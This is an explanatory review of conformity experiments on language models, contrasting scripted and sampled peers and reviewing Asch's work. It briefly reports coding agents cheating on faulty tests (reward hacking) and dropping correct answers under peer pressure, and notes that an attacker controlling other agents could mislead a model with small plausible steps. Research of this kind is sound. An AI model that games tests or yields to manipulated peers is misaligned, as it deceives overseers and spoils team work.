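# Scripted Confederates and Sampled Peers in Experiments on Language-Model Conformity

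## Scripted confederates and sampled peers: what the two designs are

Conformity is a shift in a person's stated judgement or behaviour towards that of the people around them. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for about a century, and in the 2020s computer scientists began to run the same kind of experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They are interested partly because developers now connect several models into teams that read one another's messages, and a model that drops a right answer because the others gave a wrong one can spoil the whole team's work.

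In every experiment of this kind, the researcher measures the conformity of a subject, a person or model who sees the answers of one or more peers. Scripted peers, or confederates in the older vocabulary of psychology, give answers the researcher wrote in advance. Sampled peers are other models or people who answer for themselves, and the researcher shows the subject whatever they said. The subject can see the same question and the same list of answers in both designs, but researchers learn different things about the subject from each. Most of the published work on language models uses scripted peers.

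### Asch's line experiment

The scripted design goes back to Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, who described the procedure in full in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). Seven to nine male college students sat in two rows in a classroom. The experimenter placed two cards at the front, one with a single black line and the other with three lines numbered 1 to 3, exactly one of which matched the first in length. The students took turns, in seating order, calling out the number of the matching line. They did this 18 times in about 20 minutes.

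All but one of the students had met the experimenter beforehand. They all called out the same wrong line on the 12 critical trials, missing the true length by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and answered correctly on the six neutral trials. The remaining student, the subject, knew nothing of this. The others left him the second-to-last seat so that he would hear nearly everyone else answer before his turn without sitting anywhere conspicuous.

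For comparison, 37 students from a similar college population judged the same lines on paper, without knowing what their neighbours wrote. They erred on 0.7% of the critical trials, while the 123 subjects who faced a unanimous wrong majority erred on 36.8%. Individual results in the majority condition varied widely, with 29 subjects never erring and six erring on all twelve critical trials.

That 36.8% includes errors that didn't match the majority's answer. When the majority chose the worse of the two wrong lines, subjects sometimes chose the less wrong one, a compromise that Asch's tables record 50 times. Excluding these compromises, 492 of the 1,476 critical answers, or one third, matched the majority's.

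Asch fixed much of this situation for several reasons, the most basic being that it would not otherwise occur. Students who err on fewer than 1% of trials when alone will almost never all make the same error together, so a researcher who wants to see a whole group contradict one person about a plain fact has to arrange it. Controlling the majority also let Asch show the same three lines four times, with the majority choosing the nearer wrong line twice and the farther one twice, so that only the size of the group's error changed. On the neutral trials, the majority answered correctly to keep the subject from suspecting collusion, as Asch (1955) explained in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, a shorter account for *Scientific American*. In the few cases where a subject did suspect it, the experimenter stopped the session and discarded the result.

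Asch also told the confederates how to behave. They were to speak clearly and firmly, and not to argue with the subject, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers. Asch had less control over this, and he reports that the confederates sometimes answered too quickly or too quietly and that the experimenters held occasional discussions to correct them. The experimenters did not control how well the subject knew the others, which varied from college to college.

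### From the classroom to the prompt

A language model has no classroom to sit in, so researchers turn the scene into text. The prompt poses a question, lists what the other participants have answered, and asks the model for its own answer last. An invented example:

> You are the last of six people answering a quiz. Which planet orbits closest to the Sun: (A) Mercury, (B) Venus or (C) Mars? Ana chose B, Tom chose B, Priya chose B, Luis chose B and Mei chose B. It is your turn. Reply with one letter.

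Ana, Tom and the rest are fictional. The researcher wrote their responses as five short, fixed strings. If the model answers A when asked the question alone and B when given this prompt, the researcher counts this as a case of conformity.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, built their experiment in this way. They first put each question to the model alone and recorded its answer, then put it again as a dialogue in which every earlier participant had chosen the same wrong option, and varied the number of participants from two to ten. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, used six added agents and likewise placed the subject last, citing Asch for the arrangement. (His subjects in fact sat last but one, a difference that probably matters little when nobody reacts to the subject's answer.)

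Critics objected that Asch's confederates might influence the subject through eye contact or other stray cues. Text can exclude such cues more fully than Asch could, so Zhu and colleagues used as their base condition a transcript in which the confederates state their choice and nothing else. They then added neutral, confident and uncertain phrasings.

### Where the peers' behaviour can come from

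Several arrangements fall between a typed list of answers and a room full of people talking freely, and they differ in how much the researcher decides.

| Source of the peers' behaviour | What the researcher fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | The answer, the wording, the order and the number of peers | Nothing on the peers' side |
| Templates | The answer, and a stock of names and phrasings | Which name or phrasing a given trial draws |
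| Rules that react to the subject | The rule, for instance "choose an answer the subject did not give" | The answer itself, which depends on what the subject said first |
| Instructed models | The position each peer holds | Wording, arguments and persistence |
| Recorded answers | Which recordings the subject sees | What the recorded model or person answered |
| Live agents | The models, their instructions and the order of speaking | Everything they say, including replies to the subject |
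| People acting freely | Who takes part and the instructions they get | Everything they say and do |

The first three rows are scripted designs and the last three are sampled ones. Studies often mix them. Zhu and colleagues used templates to set the confederates' tones. The confederates all name King's College as the oldest college in Cambridge, but one says it thinks the answer is King's and another offers it as an opinion. For questions of opinion, where no answer is wrong, the same study used a rule, because the researchers needed the model's own answer before they could make the confederates disagree with it. A script can also span several rounds. In one protocol from Weng and colleagues, the added agents answer correctly for several rounds and then all give a wrong answer in the last.

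Researchers who script the peers' text still have to choose which wrong answer the peers give, and that choice can decide the result. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared scripted answers close to the model's own output with answers far from it. The models conformed readily to the close answers and hardly at all to the far ones. A single conformity rate from a scripted experiment therefore reflects both the model and the wrong answer the researcher chose.

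Instructed models fall somewhere between the two designs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied teams of coding agents that could cheat on a faulty test. In some conditions the agents saw a team chat in which a cheater endorsed the shortcut or an honest agent warned against it. The researchers scripted who endorsed and who warned, but a model wrote the words of each message from a fixed prompt. They kept a hash of every message, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does.

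The distinction between scripted and sampled peers is separate from the distinction between artificial and real ones. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral judgement in people, six human confederates joined a video call with one genuine participant, cameras and microphones on, and all gave the same predetermined answer. The confederates were real people, but their answers were fully scripted. Conversely, a model that answers a question honestly, without being told that anyone will pass its answer on, is a sampled peer.

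Selecting among sampled answers also makes a design partly scripted. If a researcher collects a thousand genuine answers and then shows the subject only the wrong ones, each answer is sampled, but the researcher has chosen the peer configuration, which is the full set of answers that the subject sees.

### The reasons researchers give for scripting

Bose (2026) makes the most compact case for scripted confederates in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, an August 2026 preprint. It introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that reruns classic psychology experiments on language models, including Asch's, with five confederates who write into a shared transcript before the subject answers. Bose writes that the peers are "scripted rather than sampled" because this matches Asch's confederates, whom the experimenter controlled, and because it removes peer-behaviour variance, which is variation in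 the subject's results caused by differences in what the peers did.

Bose justifies scripting the peers in a single sentence of the methods section and does not estimate how much variance sampled peers would have introduced. The preprint does limit its claims to individual agents under controlled social stimuli and makes none about agents that interact freely. The appeal to Asch is fair, since a model should see roughly what Asch's subjects saw if it is to be compared with them. But a transcript controls more than Asch could. His confederates mumbled, hurried and had to be reminded of their parts, and fixed text removes that variation. The value of removing variance depends on what the experiment is meant to estimate, which needs a more formal treatment.

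Scripting a peer lets researchers test whether peers influence behaviour. Criminologists have long observed that people who break rules tend to have friends who break rules, but since people choose their friends, the correlation cannot show whether the friends had any influence. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put three live agents on a team with a scripted fourth, which was randomly assigned to admit to cheating, report that it had been honest, or stay silent. They write that its message can be "held exactly constant", so every team in a condition reads the same words. The fourth agent is on the team even in the silent condition, so a difference between conditions comes from what the message contained, not from the agent's presence.

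A researcher could randomly assign live peers as well as scripted ones, drawing some from a model that often cheats and others from one that rarely does. The comparison would still be causal, but the treatment would be exposure to a certain kind of teammate, including all the different things such a teammate might say. A script narrows the treatment to one message, so the findings may apply only to that message.

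*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* gives a similar reason for a design with people. The researchers always called on the real participant third from last, so that each real participant heard the same run of unanimous opinions before speaking. They describe the set-up as keeping "full experimental control".

Scripted peers also require fewer model calls and are easier to reuse. A trial with five live peers who each answer once takes six calls to a model, while a trial with five scripted peers takes one. The difference is large over a benchmark with tens of thousands of trials, and it grows if the peers talk for several rounds. Another laboratory can also paste the same transcript into a new model years later, whereas a live peer may run on a model that its developer has since changed or withdrawn. A fixed script does not make the outcome repeatable, though, because the subject's own replies can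 still vary. Bose ran every condition with 20 random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, a setting at which the model's replies differ from run to run.

### How the studies count conformity

The most natural measure is the conformity rate, the share of trials in which the subject adopts the peers' answer. Studies differ in which trials they include, and some use the same term for the rate of a different event.

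Asch counted all errors on critical trials and divided by all critical trials. That works because his task was so easy: with 0.7% errors in the control group, almost any error under pressure is an effect of the pressure. Questions for language models are usually harder, and a wrong answer there may be plain ignorance. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept, for factual questions, only those that the model had answered correctly alone, and counted how often it then gave the confederates' answer. Weng and colleagues also divide by the questions answered correctly alone, but they count every change to a wrong answer, whether or not it is the one the peers gave:

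conformity rate = (questions right alone and wrong with peers) ÷ (questions right alone)

This is a rate of harmful revision, in which the subject changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing peers' responses. It excludes cases in which the subject's first answer was already wrong and the subject switched to a different wrong answer because the group gave it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Ten of the wrong answers happen to match the ones the peers will later give. The model then answers the same questions with a group of peers who all give the same wrong answer to each one. Of its 60 right answers, 15 change to the group's answer and 3 change to a different wrong answer. Of its 40 wrong answers, the 10 that matched the group's stay the same, 15 change to the group's answer,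 and 15 are still wrong but differ from the group's.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, out of all questions (Asch's count) | 58 ÷ 100 | 58% |
| Answers that match the group, out of all questions | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Moves to the group's answer, out of questions where the model did not already agree | 30 ÷ 90 | 33% |
| Harmful revisions, out of questions right alone (Weng and colleagues) | 18 ÷ 60 | 30% |
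| Moves to the group's answer, out of questions right alone (Zhu and colleagues) | 15 ÷ 60 | 25% |
| Harmful revisions, out of all questions | 18 ÷ 100 | 18% |

The same model behavior produces six figures, ranging from 18% to 58%. All six are correct, but the difference between one paper's 30% and another's 18% may come only from the choice of denominator. The problem also arises within a single paper that compares models. If a stronger model gets 90 questions right alone and, like the weaker model, makes 18 harmful revisions, its rate is 20% against the weaker model's 30%, and the two rates are calculated over different sets of questions.

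Some experiments do not collect a first answer that the agent can later revise. Ozer and colleagues, for example, compare the share of agents that cheat beside a scripted cheater with the share that cheat beside a silent teammate. This comparison between groups can show that the peer's message raised cheating overall, but not which agents would have stayed honest without it.

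## What variance scripting removes, and how it changes the question

One reason to script the peers is to remove variance in their behaviour. How much this helps depends on how much the subject's response varies between groups and on how many subjects face the same group. A short derivation shows both effects.

### Splitting the variance in two

In a single trial, let Y be 1 if the subject conforms and 0 if it does not. Let P be the peer configuration and p(P) the subject's chance of conforming when it sees P. With sampled peers, P changes from trial to trial, so Y can vary because the peers answered differently or because the subject responded differently to the same answers.

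For any one configuration, Y behaves like a weighted coin, and its variance is p(P)(1 − p(P)). The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, says that the variance of Y is its average variance within a configuration plus the variance of p(P) across configurations:

Var(Y) = E[p(P)(1 − p(P))] + Var(p(P))

E is the average over the configurations that the peers produce. The first term is the subject's own randomness, and the second is the peer-behaviour variance. If scripting shows the same configuration in every trial, p(P) is constant and the second term is zero.

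The variance that scripting removes can be large in real models. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o the answers of four peers and controlled how many were correct. The model answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If these four configurations were equally common, differences between them would account for about 48% of the variance in whether the model answers correctly. The share would differ in practice because real groups do not produce the configurations equally often.

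### A worked example

In an invented example, sampled peers unanimously give a wrong answer in 25% of draws, and the subject then conforms 80% of the time. In the other 75%, the peers are split, and the subject conforms 10% of the time. The subject's overall conformity rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

The subject's own randomness contributes 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.1075 to the variance. The peers contribute 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.275)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.275)² = 0.0919. The total variance is 0.199.

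Now the researcher scripts a unanimous wrong group for every trial. The peers no longer contribute any variance, but the variance from the subject's own randomness rises from 0.1075 to 0.16, because a subject that conforms 80% of the time is less predictable than one that conforms 10% of the time. Total variance therefore falls only from 0.199 to 0.16.

Scripting the peers does not always reduce the variance of a single yes-or-no trial. That variance depends only on the overall conformity rate and peaks at 50%, so a script that pushes the rate towards 50% makes each trial noisier. For example, if the subject conformed to unanimous groups half the time instead of 80%, the variance would be 0.16 with sampled peers and 0.25 with the script.

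Scripting makes a much bigger difference when many subjects see the same sampled peer answers. Suppose the researcher collects one set of peer answers, shows it to 20 subjects and averages their results. Averaging reduces the variance from the subjects' own randomness to a twentieth of what it would be for a single subject. The variance from the peers stays at its full size because all 20 subjects saw the same answers.

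| | Sampled peers | Scripted unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity rate | 0.275 | 0.8 |
| Subject's own randomness, one trial | 0.1075 | 0.16 |
| Peer-behaviour variance | 0.0919 | 0 |
| Total variance, one trial | 0.199 | 0.16 |
| Variance of the mean of 20 subjects who share a draw | 0.097 | 0.008 |

The last row shows a twelvefold reduction in variance, most of which is possible without a script. If each of the 20 subjects sees its own fresh draw of peers, the variance of their mean is 0.199 ÷ 20, or 0.010, close to the scripted 0.008, though this requires more model calls.

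### What a script leaves in place

Even with a script, the subject's own answers can vary from sample to sample, and researchers can measure this variation by repeating the question. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, six models each answered every multiple-choice question 100 times alone and 100 times after each scripted consensus, which gives a direct estimate of p(P) for that question. With 100 answers, the standard error of each estimate (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is at most 5 percentage points.

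The items also vary, and this can greatly change how far the model shifts. In that study, where the questions asked for the missing word in a sentence, ten unanimous peers shifted the model towards their wrong answer by an average of 49 points when it was a word the model itself sometimes wrote, and by zero when it was far in meaning from the model's favourite. So a script that makes every peer choose the same wrong option removes variance in the pattern of agreement, but the content of the answer still changes from question to question.

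*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the law of total variance to model evaluations in general. It separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions sampled. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Conformity experiments also compare answers to the same questions, with and without peers, so repeated answers are probably worth collecting there too.

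The prompt's wording is another source of variance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much of the uncertainty in a model's score comes from the questions, the wording, the choice of model and repeated runs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of it and wording for 2.7%. A conformity prompt also has to introduce the peers and report their answers, so its wording may matter more.

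Messing also shows that leaving a source of variance out of an error bar is a bigger problem in larger studies. Adding questions narrows the reported interval but doesn't reduce the variance from prompt wording, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true value. By the same reasoning, 10,000 trials with one phrasing of the peers' answers still test only that phrasing.

### Two experiments with different estimands

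In the worked example, the conformity rate was 0.275 with sampled peers and 0.8 with the script. Both figures are correct, because the two experiments have different estimands, the quantities they are designed to estimate. The sampled-peer experiment estimates E[p(P)], the subject's average chance of conforming across groups as they naturally occur. The scripted experiment estimates p(unanimous), the subject's chance of conforming to one kind of group, a unanimous one.

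Scripting the peers reduces variance but also changes the quantity being estimated, whereas reducing variance normally gives a better estimate of the same quantity. More scripted trials would bring the estimate closer to 0.8, but the researcher could not use them to estimate 0.275 without also knowing how often real peers are unanimous and what the subject does when they are split.

Both rates include cases in which the subject would have given the peers' answer anyway. To get the causal effect of a configuration, the researcher subtracts the rate at which the subject gives that answer alone. If the subject in the example chose the wrong answer 5% of the time without peers, the effect of unanimity would be 75 percentage points.

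### How long a researcher would wait for unanimity

The best practical argument for scripting, which also applied to Asch, is that unanimous errors are rare, and they can be rare even on questions much harder than his. Suppose five peers answer independently, each errs on 20% of questions, and their errors are spread evenly across three wrong options. Each peer then picks a given wrong option with probability 0.2 ÷ 3, and all five pick it with probability (0.2 ÷ 3)⁵. Because they could agree on any of the three wrong options, the chance of a unanimous error is three times that, or about 1 in 253,000. Collecting 1,000 such cases would take about 253 million questions and over a billion peer answers.

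Language models do not err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options that two models both answered incorrectly. If the models had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time, but they matched considerably more often. One pair of related Llama models matched on 97% of their shared failures. The correlation was stronger between more accurate models, so it may well grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

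Models' errors are not independent, because models fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answer when they do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both effects in one measure. The measure is the share of pairings of two models' sampled answers in which both give the same wrong answer, out of all pairings in which at least one is wrong.

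The correlation between copies of a single model is strong enough to invalidate the estimate of one in 253,000. Hao and colleagues put 4,900 questions to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on only 1,048 of them, and the published accuracies imply that all five gave the same wrong answer on roughly 11% of the full set.

These groups are less useful than they look, as another invented example shows. Suppose one question in ten contains a trap, and each model answers these questions wrongly 90% of the time, always with the same wrong answer. On the remaining questions, the models err just often enough to bring the overall error rate to 20%. Five peers will now be unanimously wrong on about one question in 17.

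But a subject of the same kind as the peers falls for the traps too. On nine out of ten of these questions, it gives the peers' wrong answer even when alone, so the researcher can't tell whether it would have conformed. Only about one question in 170 combines a unanimously wrong group with a subject that was right alone.

Even that case is doubtful. The subject's right answer was a lucky draw, and the subject would give the wrong answer 90% of the time if the researcher asked again without peers. A study that compares one answer from before the subject sees the peers' answers with one from after would record a harmful revision that the peers did not cause.

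With a script, the researcher can choose questions that the subject reliably gets right and still show it a majority that answers wrongly. But similar models would hardly ever form such a majority on those questions.

### Influence, shared causes and the choice of peers

A second argument for scripting concerns cause and effect, and it applies even when data are plentiful. Members of a group tend to behave alike, but Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, found that a researcher who only observes their behaviour generally can't tell whether the group's average behaviour influences its members. He called this the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explains the name. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, and knows nothing about optics, can't tell whether the person moves the image,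 the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

The algebra is simple in one important case. In the linear model of the earlier working paper with the same title, Manski (1991) makes each member's expected behaviour depend on the group's average and on the member's own circumstances. Apply this to teams of agents that read one another's answers. Let m be a team's error rate and d the difficulty of its question, which is the same for every member. Let β be the strength of the group's influence and γ the direct effect of difficulty. Then

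m = βm + γd, and therefore m = γd ÷ (1 − β)

The researcher can observe m and d and calculate γ ÷ (1 − β) from them, but not β itself. If errors rise by two points for each step in difficulty, the agents may be ignoring one another completely (β = 0, γ = 2) or may be strongly influenced by their team (β = 0.5, γ = 1). Data from more teams would not help, because both explanations predict the same figures.

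When the peers are scripted, the researcher sets what they say and the subject's answer can't change it, so influence runs only from the peers to the subject. The researcher can then vary the peers' answers while keeping the question fixed.

Scripts also control for shared causes of agreement, which Manski calls correlated effects. If a peer and a subject have learned the same misconception, they will agree without either having influenced the other. An experiment's set-up can create such causes by accident. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable dependence between one model's answers to different questions when the answers were drawn independently. Dependence appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Ali also found that a preference for certain answer letters linked errors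 across 24 models, although this result depended heavily on one small model. A peer and a subject that both favour option C will sometimes agree because of that shared preference.

People choose their friends, which makes the link between rule-breakers and their friends hard to interpret. Peer selection can mislead in teams of agents too. The software that runs a team may send hard questions to particular agents or let an agent decide whose messages to read. Agents may then agree because of how they were grouped, not because they influenced one another. Having the researcher assign the peers rules out this explanation.

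These are good reasons for one-way exposure and random assignment, but a researcher can have both without writing the answers. Recorded peers, like scripted ones, cannot react to the subject. If a researcher collects many genuine answers to the same question and randomly picks which ones each subject sees, neither a shared misconception nor the choice of peers can explain a difference between subjects who saw different answers. This works only where the recorded answers differ, so the problem of rarity returns. Live peers are harder to handle because randomly assigning them to groups, which Manski (1991) lists as a separate source of evidence, controls who meets whom but doesn't stop them from influencing one another once they start to talk.

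### The case against a single script

Psychologists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether a few controlled stimuli can support general conclusions. Egon Brunswik made the classic case that they cannot. As *Keep it real* recounts, he accused psychology of a "double standard" because researchers sampled their subjects to generalise to a population, but did not sample the situations they put them in. The usual practice, which he called systematic design, reduces the world to a few hand-picked variables. Brunswik wanted representative design, in which researchers sample situations as they occur, with their natural frequencies and correlations. A study that runs 15 language models on one transcript of unanimous peers has the same double standard.

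Correlations matter because subjects use them. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, on short descriptions of patients used to test medical advice, gives the example of age. Older people have a higher risk of certain diseases. If an experimenter varies age independently of everything else, that link disappears, and subjects may decide differently than they would with real cases.

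When the five copies of GPT-4o agreed on an answer, the figures from Hao and colleagues imply that they were right about 85% of the time. A subject that trusts a unanimous group under those conditions is using evidence sensibly. In an Asch-style script, the group is wrong on every critical trial. The script changes what Brunswik called the "ecological validity" of unanimity, meaning its correlation with being right. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* points out that he coined the term for the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates, and that people only later used it to mean that an experiment resembles real life. The scripted experiment makes a usually reliable cue always misleading and counts the subject's reliance on it as conformity. The resulting conformity rate is still a fact about the subject, but a high rate doesn't show that the subject handles peer answers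 badly in general.

A related objection is statistical. In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers tested a handful of words, analysed the results as if no other words existed, and then drew conclusions about language. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates it with two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak"; in the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Readers want the second finding, but it is justified only if the analysis allows for the possibility that other nouns and verbs would have given a different result.

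Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should.

The same thing could happen with sampled peers, as the invented subject from the worked example shows. Suppose a researcher draws 50 peer configurations and shows each to 20 subjects, for 1,000 trials. Treating all the trials as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, but the correct figure is 4.4 because there were only 50 draws of peers. If the researcher compared two equally conformist models this way, each with its own draws, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 53%.

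Using a single script causes this miscalculation only when the researcher draws conclusions about how models respond to peers in general, rather than to that script. Data from one script cannot show how much the result would change with another, so no statistical correction is possible.

Tal Yarkoni extended the argument from stimuli to nearly everything that psychologists hold fixed, including tasks, instructions and research sites. In *The Generalizability Crisis*, he argued that psychologists' verbal conclusions routinely go far beyond what their statistical models support. Several replies rejected his diagnosis. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, objected that researchers cannot sample from all possible ways to measure a psychological concept, because nobody can define that set. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological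 theories* (2021) argued that generalisation comes from a theory of what different cases have in common, and that repeating an effect in many settings does not supply one. *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) was more sympathetic to Yarkoni's concerns but less gloomy, and pointed to tools that researchers already have, namely incremental steps and meta-analysis, the pooling of results across studies.

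### When one configuration is the right target

Researchers who use a single script can answer that they were not trying to estimate an average. An experiment can legitimately estimate the causal effect of one known configuration, even a rare one. Asch wanted to know whether a unanimous group could make someone deny what was visible, and the answer doesn't depend on how often groups do this in ordinary life. Wang similarly allows that a researcher who cares only about a specific set of test questions, such as the published questions of a driving theory test, can ignore the noise from drawing that set.

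Some practical questions also concern a single configuration. An attacker who controls the other agents in a system will choose whatever configuration works best, so how often it occurs naturally doesn't matter. A single configuration can also serve as a baseline. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) shows each model seven unanimously wrong peers, which it calls "maximal pressure", and measures how much an ally or a label describing the peers changes the result from that baseline.

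Whether a given script applies the most pressure is a separate question that has to be tested. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* found that going from five peers to ten changed the average effect by less than three points, and for one model, GPT-6 Sol, the effect shrank. The study suggests that someone who wanted to mislead a model would do better with a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents, than with a large group pushing an answer far from the model's own. Researchers therefore have to search for the worst case, because making the peers unanimous does not guarantee it.

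The defence of scripting justifies claims about how often a model conforms to a particular transcript, but not claims about its general conformity rate or its rank among other models, since one model may be more sensitive to unanimity and another to a split group.

### Sampling many scripts

Researchers can close part of this gap without giving up control by writing many scripts and drawing from them at random. They can vary the size of the group, the split of its answers, the wrong option and the wording. Every subject still sees text that cannot react to it, so the causal argument still holds, and researchers can now estimate how much the result depends on the script. Messing's framework offers a rule for what to vary. It treats questions and wordings as random draws because researchers want to generalise beyond the ones they used, and the model and its temperature as fixed because researchers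 usually choose these on purpose. A peer configuration could be treated as random or fixed, depending on the claim.

The objection from Lakens and colleagues has little force when applied to the peers' answers. Five peers choosing among four options can produce only 56 tallies, or 1,024 sequences if the order of speaking matters. A researcher could test every tally and average the results, weighted by how often each tally occurs in real groups. The possible wordings can't be listed this way, so whoever writes the scripts decides what range of phrasings, names and tones to include, and the result holds for that range.

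The best way to allocate trials also depends on the estimand. To estimate p(P) for one script, a researcher should run that script as many times as possible, but for an average over scripts it is better to use each script once. If scripts varied as much as the peers in the worked example, 1,000 trials spread over 50 scripts would give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if each trial used a new script.

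## Confederates in experiments on people

After Asch found that a unanimous majority could make subjects err on more than a third of critical trials, he changed the confederates' scripts to find out which features of the majority mattered.

### What Asch changed in the script

One series varied the size of the majority. Asch set single subjects against between one and 15 opponents, all giving the same wrong answers, and reported these error rates:

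| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

The error rate rose steeply up to three opponents and then levelled off, with subjects facing 15 opponents erring about as often as those facing three. Asch does not say how many subjects he tested with each number of opponents, so the small differences beyond three are best ignored.

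In another series, the subject had a partner who gave the right answer, and the error rate fell to a quarter of what it was against a unanimous group. The partner was sometimes a confederate told to answer correctly and sometimes a second real subject who did not know about the arrangement. Asch thus put a sampled peer among scripted ones, but his article reports both kinds of partner together. *Conformity*, a teaching chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues on the experiment and its replications, gives an error rate of 5% with a confederate as partner, whereas a quarter of the 36.8% rate against a unanimous group is about 9%. If both figures are right, a real subject helped less as a partner than a confederate did, which would make sense because he was under the same pressure and could give in to it.

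A truthful partner might have reduced errors because he was right or simply because he disagreed with the majority. To test this, Asch had a confederate choose one of the two wrong lines while the majority chose the other. When the dissenter chose the line closer to the correct length, errors fell by about a third. When he chose the worse line, they fell to 9%, roughly as low as with a truthful partner. The second result is good evidence that disagreement itself matters, because the dissenter was more wrong than the majority. The two results are harder to compare with each other, because the majority's answer changed along with the dissenter's.

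Asch could also change the group partway through a session. In one experiment, a confederate answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 subjects made no errors. The confederate then joined the majority, and the subjects' errors rose to about the level Asch had found with a unanimous majority throughout. In a variation, the confederate instead left the room, after saying beforehand that he had an appointment with the dean. Errors rose again, but less. A researcher could hardly rely on a sincere participant to answer correctly six times in a row and then switch to the majority at a set point.

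The error rate varied widely within a session, even though the majority's answers were fixed. According to the tables in Asch's longer 1956 report, 17.1% of subjects erred on the first critical trial and 54.5% on the fourth, against the same unanimous group. When the lines from the first critical trial reappeared in the second half, with the same wrong answer from the majority, the error rate doubled to 35%. The lines from the fourth trial produced almost the same rate both times. Both the earlier trials and the lines themselves therefore affected how often subjects erred. Asch hoped to find an error so obvious that nobody would follow it, but some subjects still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches.

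### Signal lights instead of actors

Asch needed six to eight confederates for each subject, but Richard Crutchfield replaced them with an electrical panel. *Conformity and character* (Crutchfield, 1955) drew on a three-day assessment of 100 men at the Institute of Personality Assessment and Research in 1953. The encyclopedia article *Crutchfield situation* describes the apparatus. Five participants sat in separate cubicles and answered by flipping switches. Each panel had five rows of eleven lights, one row per participant. The experimenter controlled the lights but told participants that the panels were connected and would show everyone's answers.

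All five people could therefore be subjects at once. Testing 100 people would take 20 sessions, while Asch's design would take 100 sessions and several hundred appearances by confederates. The lights also removed any variation in how the confederates spoke.

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which someone takes other people's answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which someone goes along to win approval or avoid ridicule. Deutsch and Gerard, also in 1955, hypothesised that normative influence would weaken when people believed that nobody could identify their judgement. Crutchfield's subjects believed that their answers were on display, but they did not have to say them aloud to a room full of people. His apparatus therefore probably kept most of the informational influence and lost some of the normative influence. A prompt that lists five answers is more like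 Crutchfield's panel than Asch's classroom.

### How far results differ when every majority is scripted

Results can differ between experiments even when each one keeps its peers' behaviour constant. In 1996 Bond and Smith pooled 133 studies that used Asch's line task. According to Adetula and colleagues' summary of this meta-analysis, conformity was higher in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group than on the individual, and it declined over the decades. It also depended on the size and unanimity of the majority, as Asch had found. Only 17 of the 133 studies came from outside the United States and Europe, so the evidence about other cultures is limited.

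Given these differences, Asch's 36.8% reflects a particular population at a particular time as well as the peers' scripted behavior. Asch found less variation among his own subjects. Mean error rates at his three colleges were 33.4%, 43.0% and 39.3%, and the differences were not statistically significant, although the students came from quite different backgrounds.

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), a recent replication of Asch's experiment, put 210 subjects one at a time into groups with five confederates. Adetula and colleagues report that subjects who received no payment for accuracy erred 33% of the time, close to Asch's error rate of 36.8%. Other subjects earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of a fixed fee of 20 francs, and they erred 25% of the time. Because the extra payment did not make the lines easier to see, some of the subjects who erred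 without it probably knew the right answer and gave the wrong one anyway. For political statements, where no answer was correct, the conformity rate was 38%.

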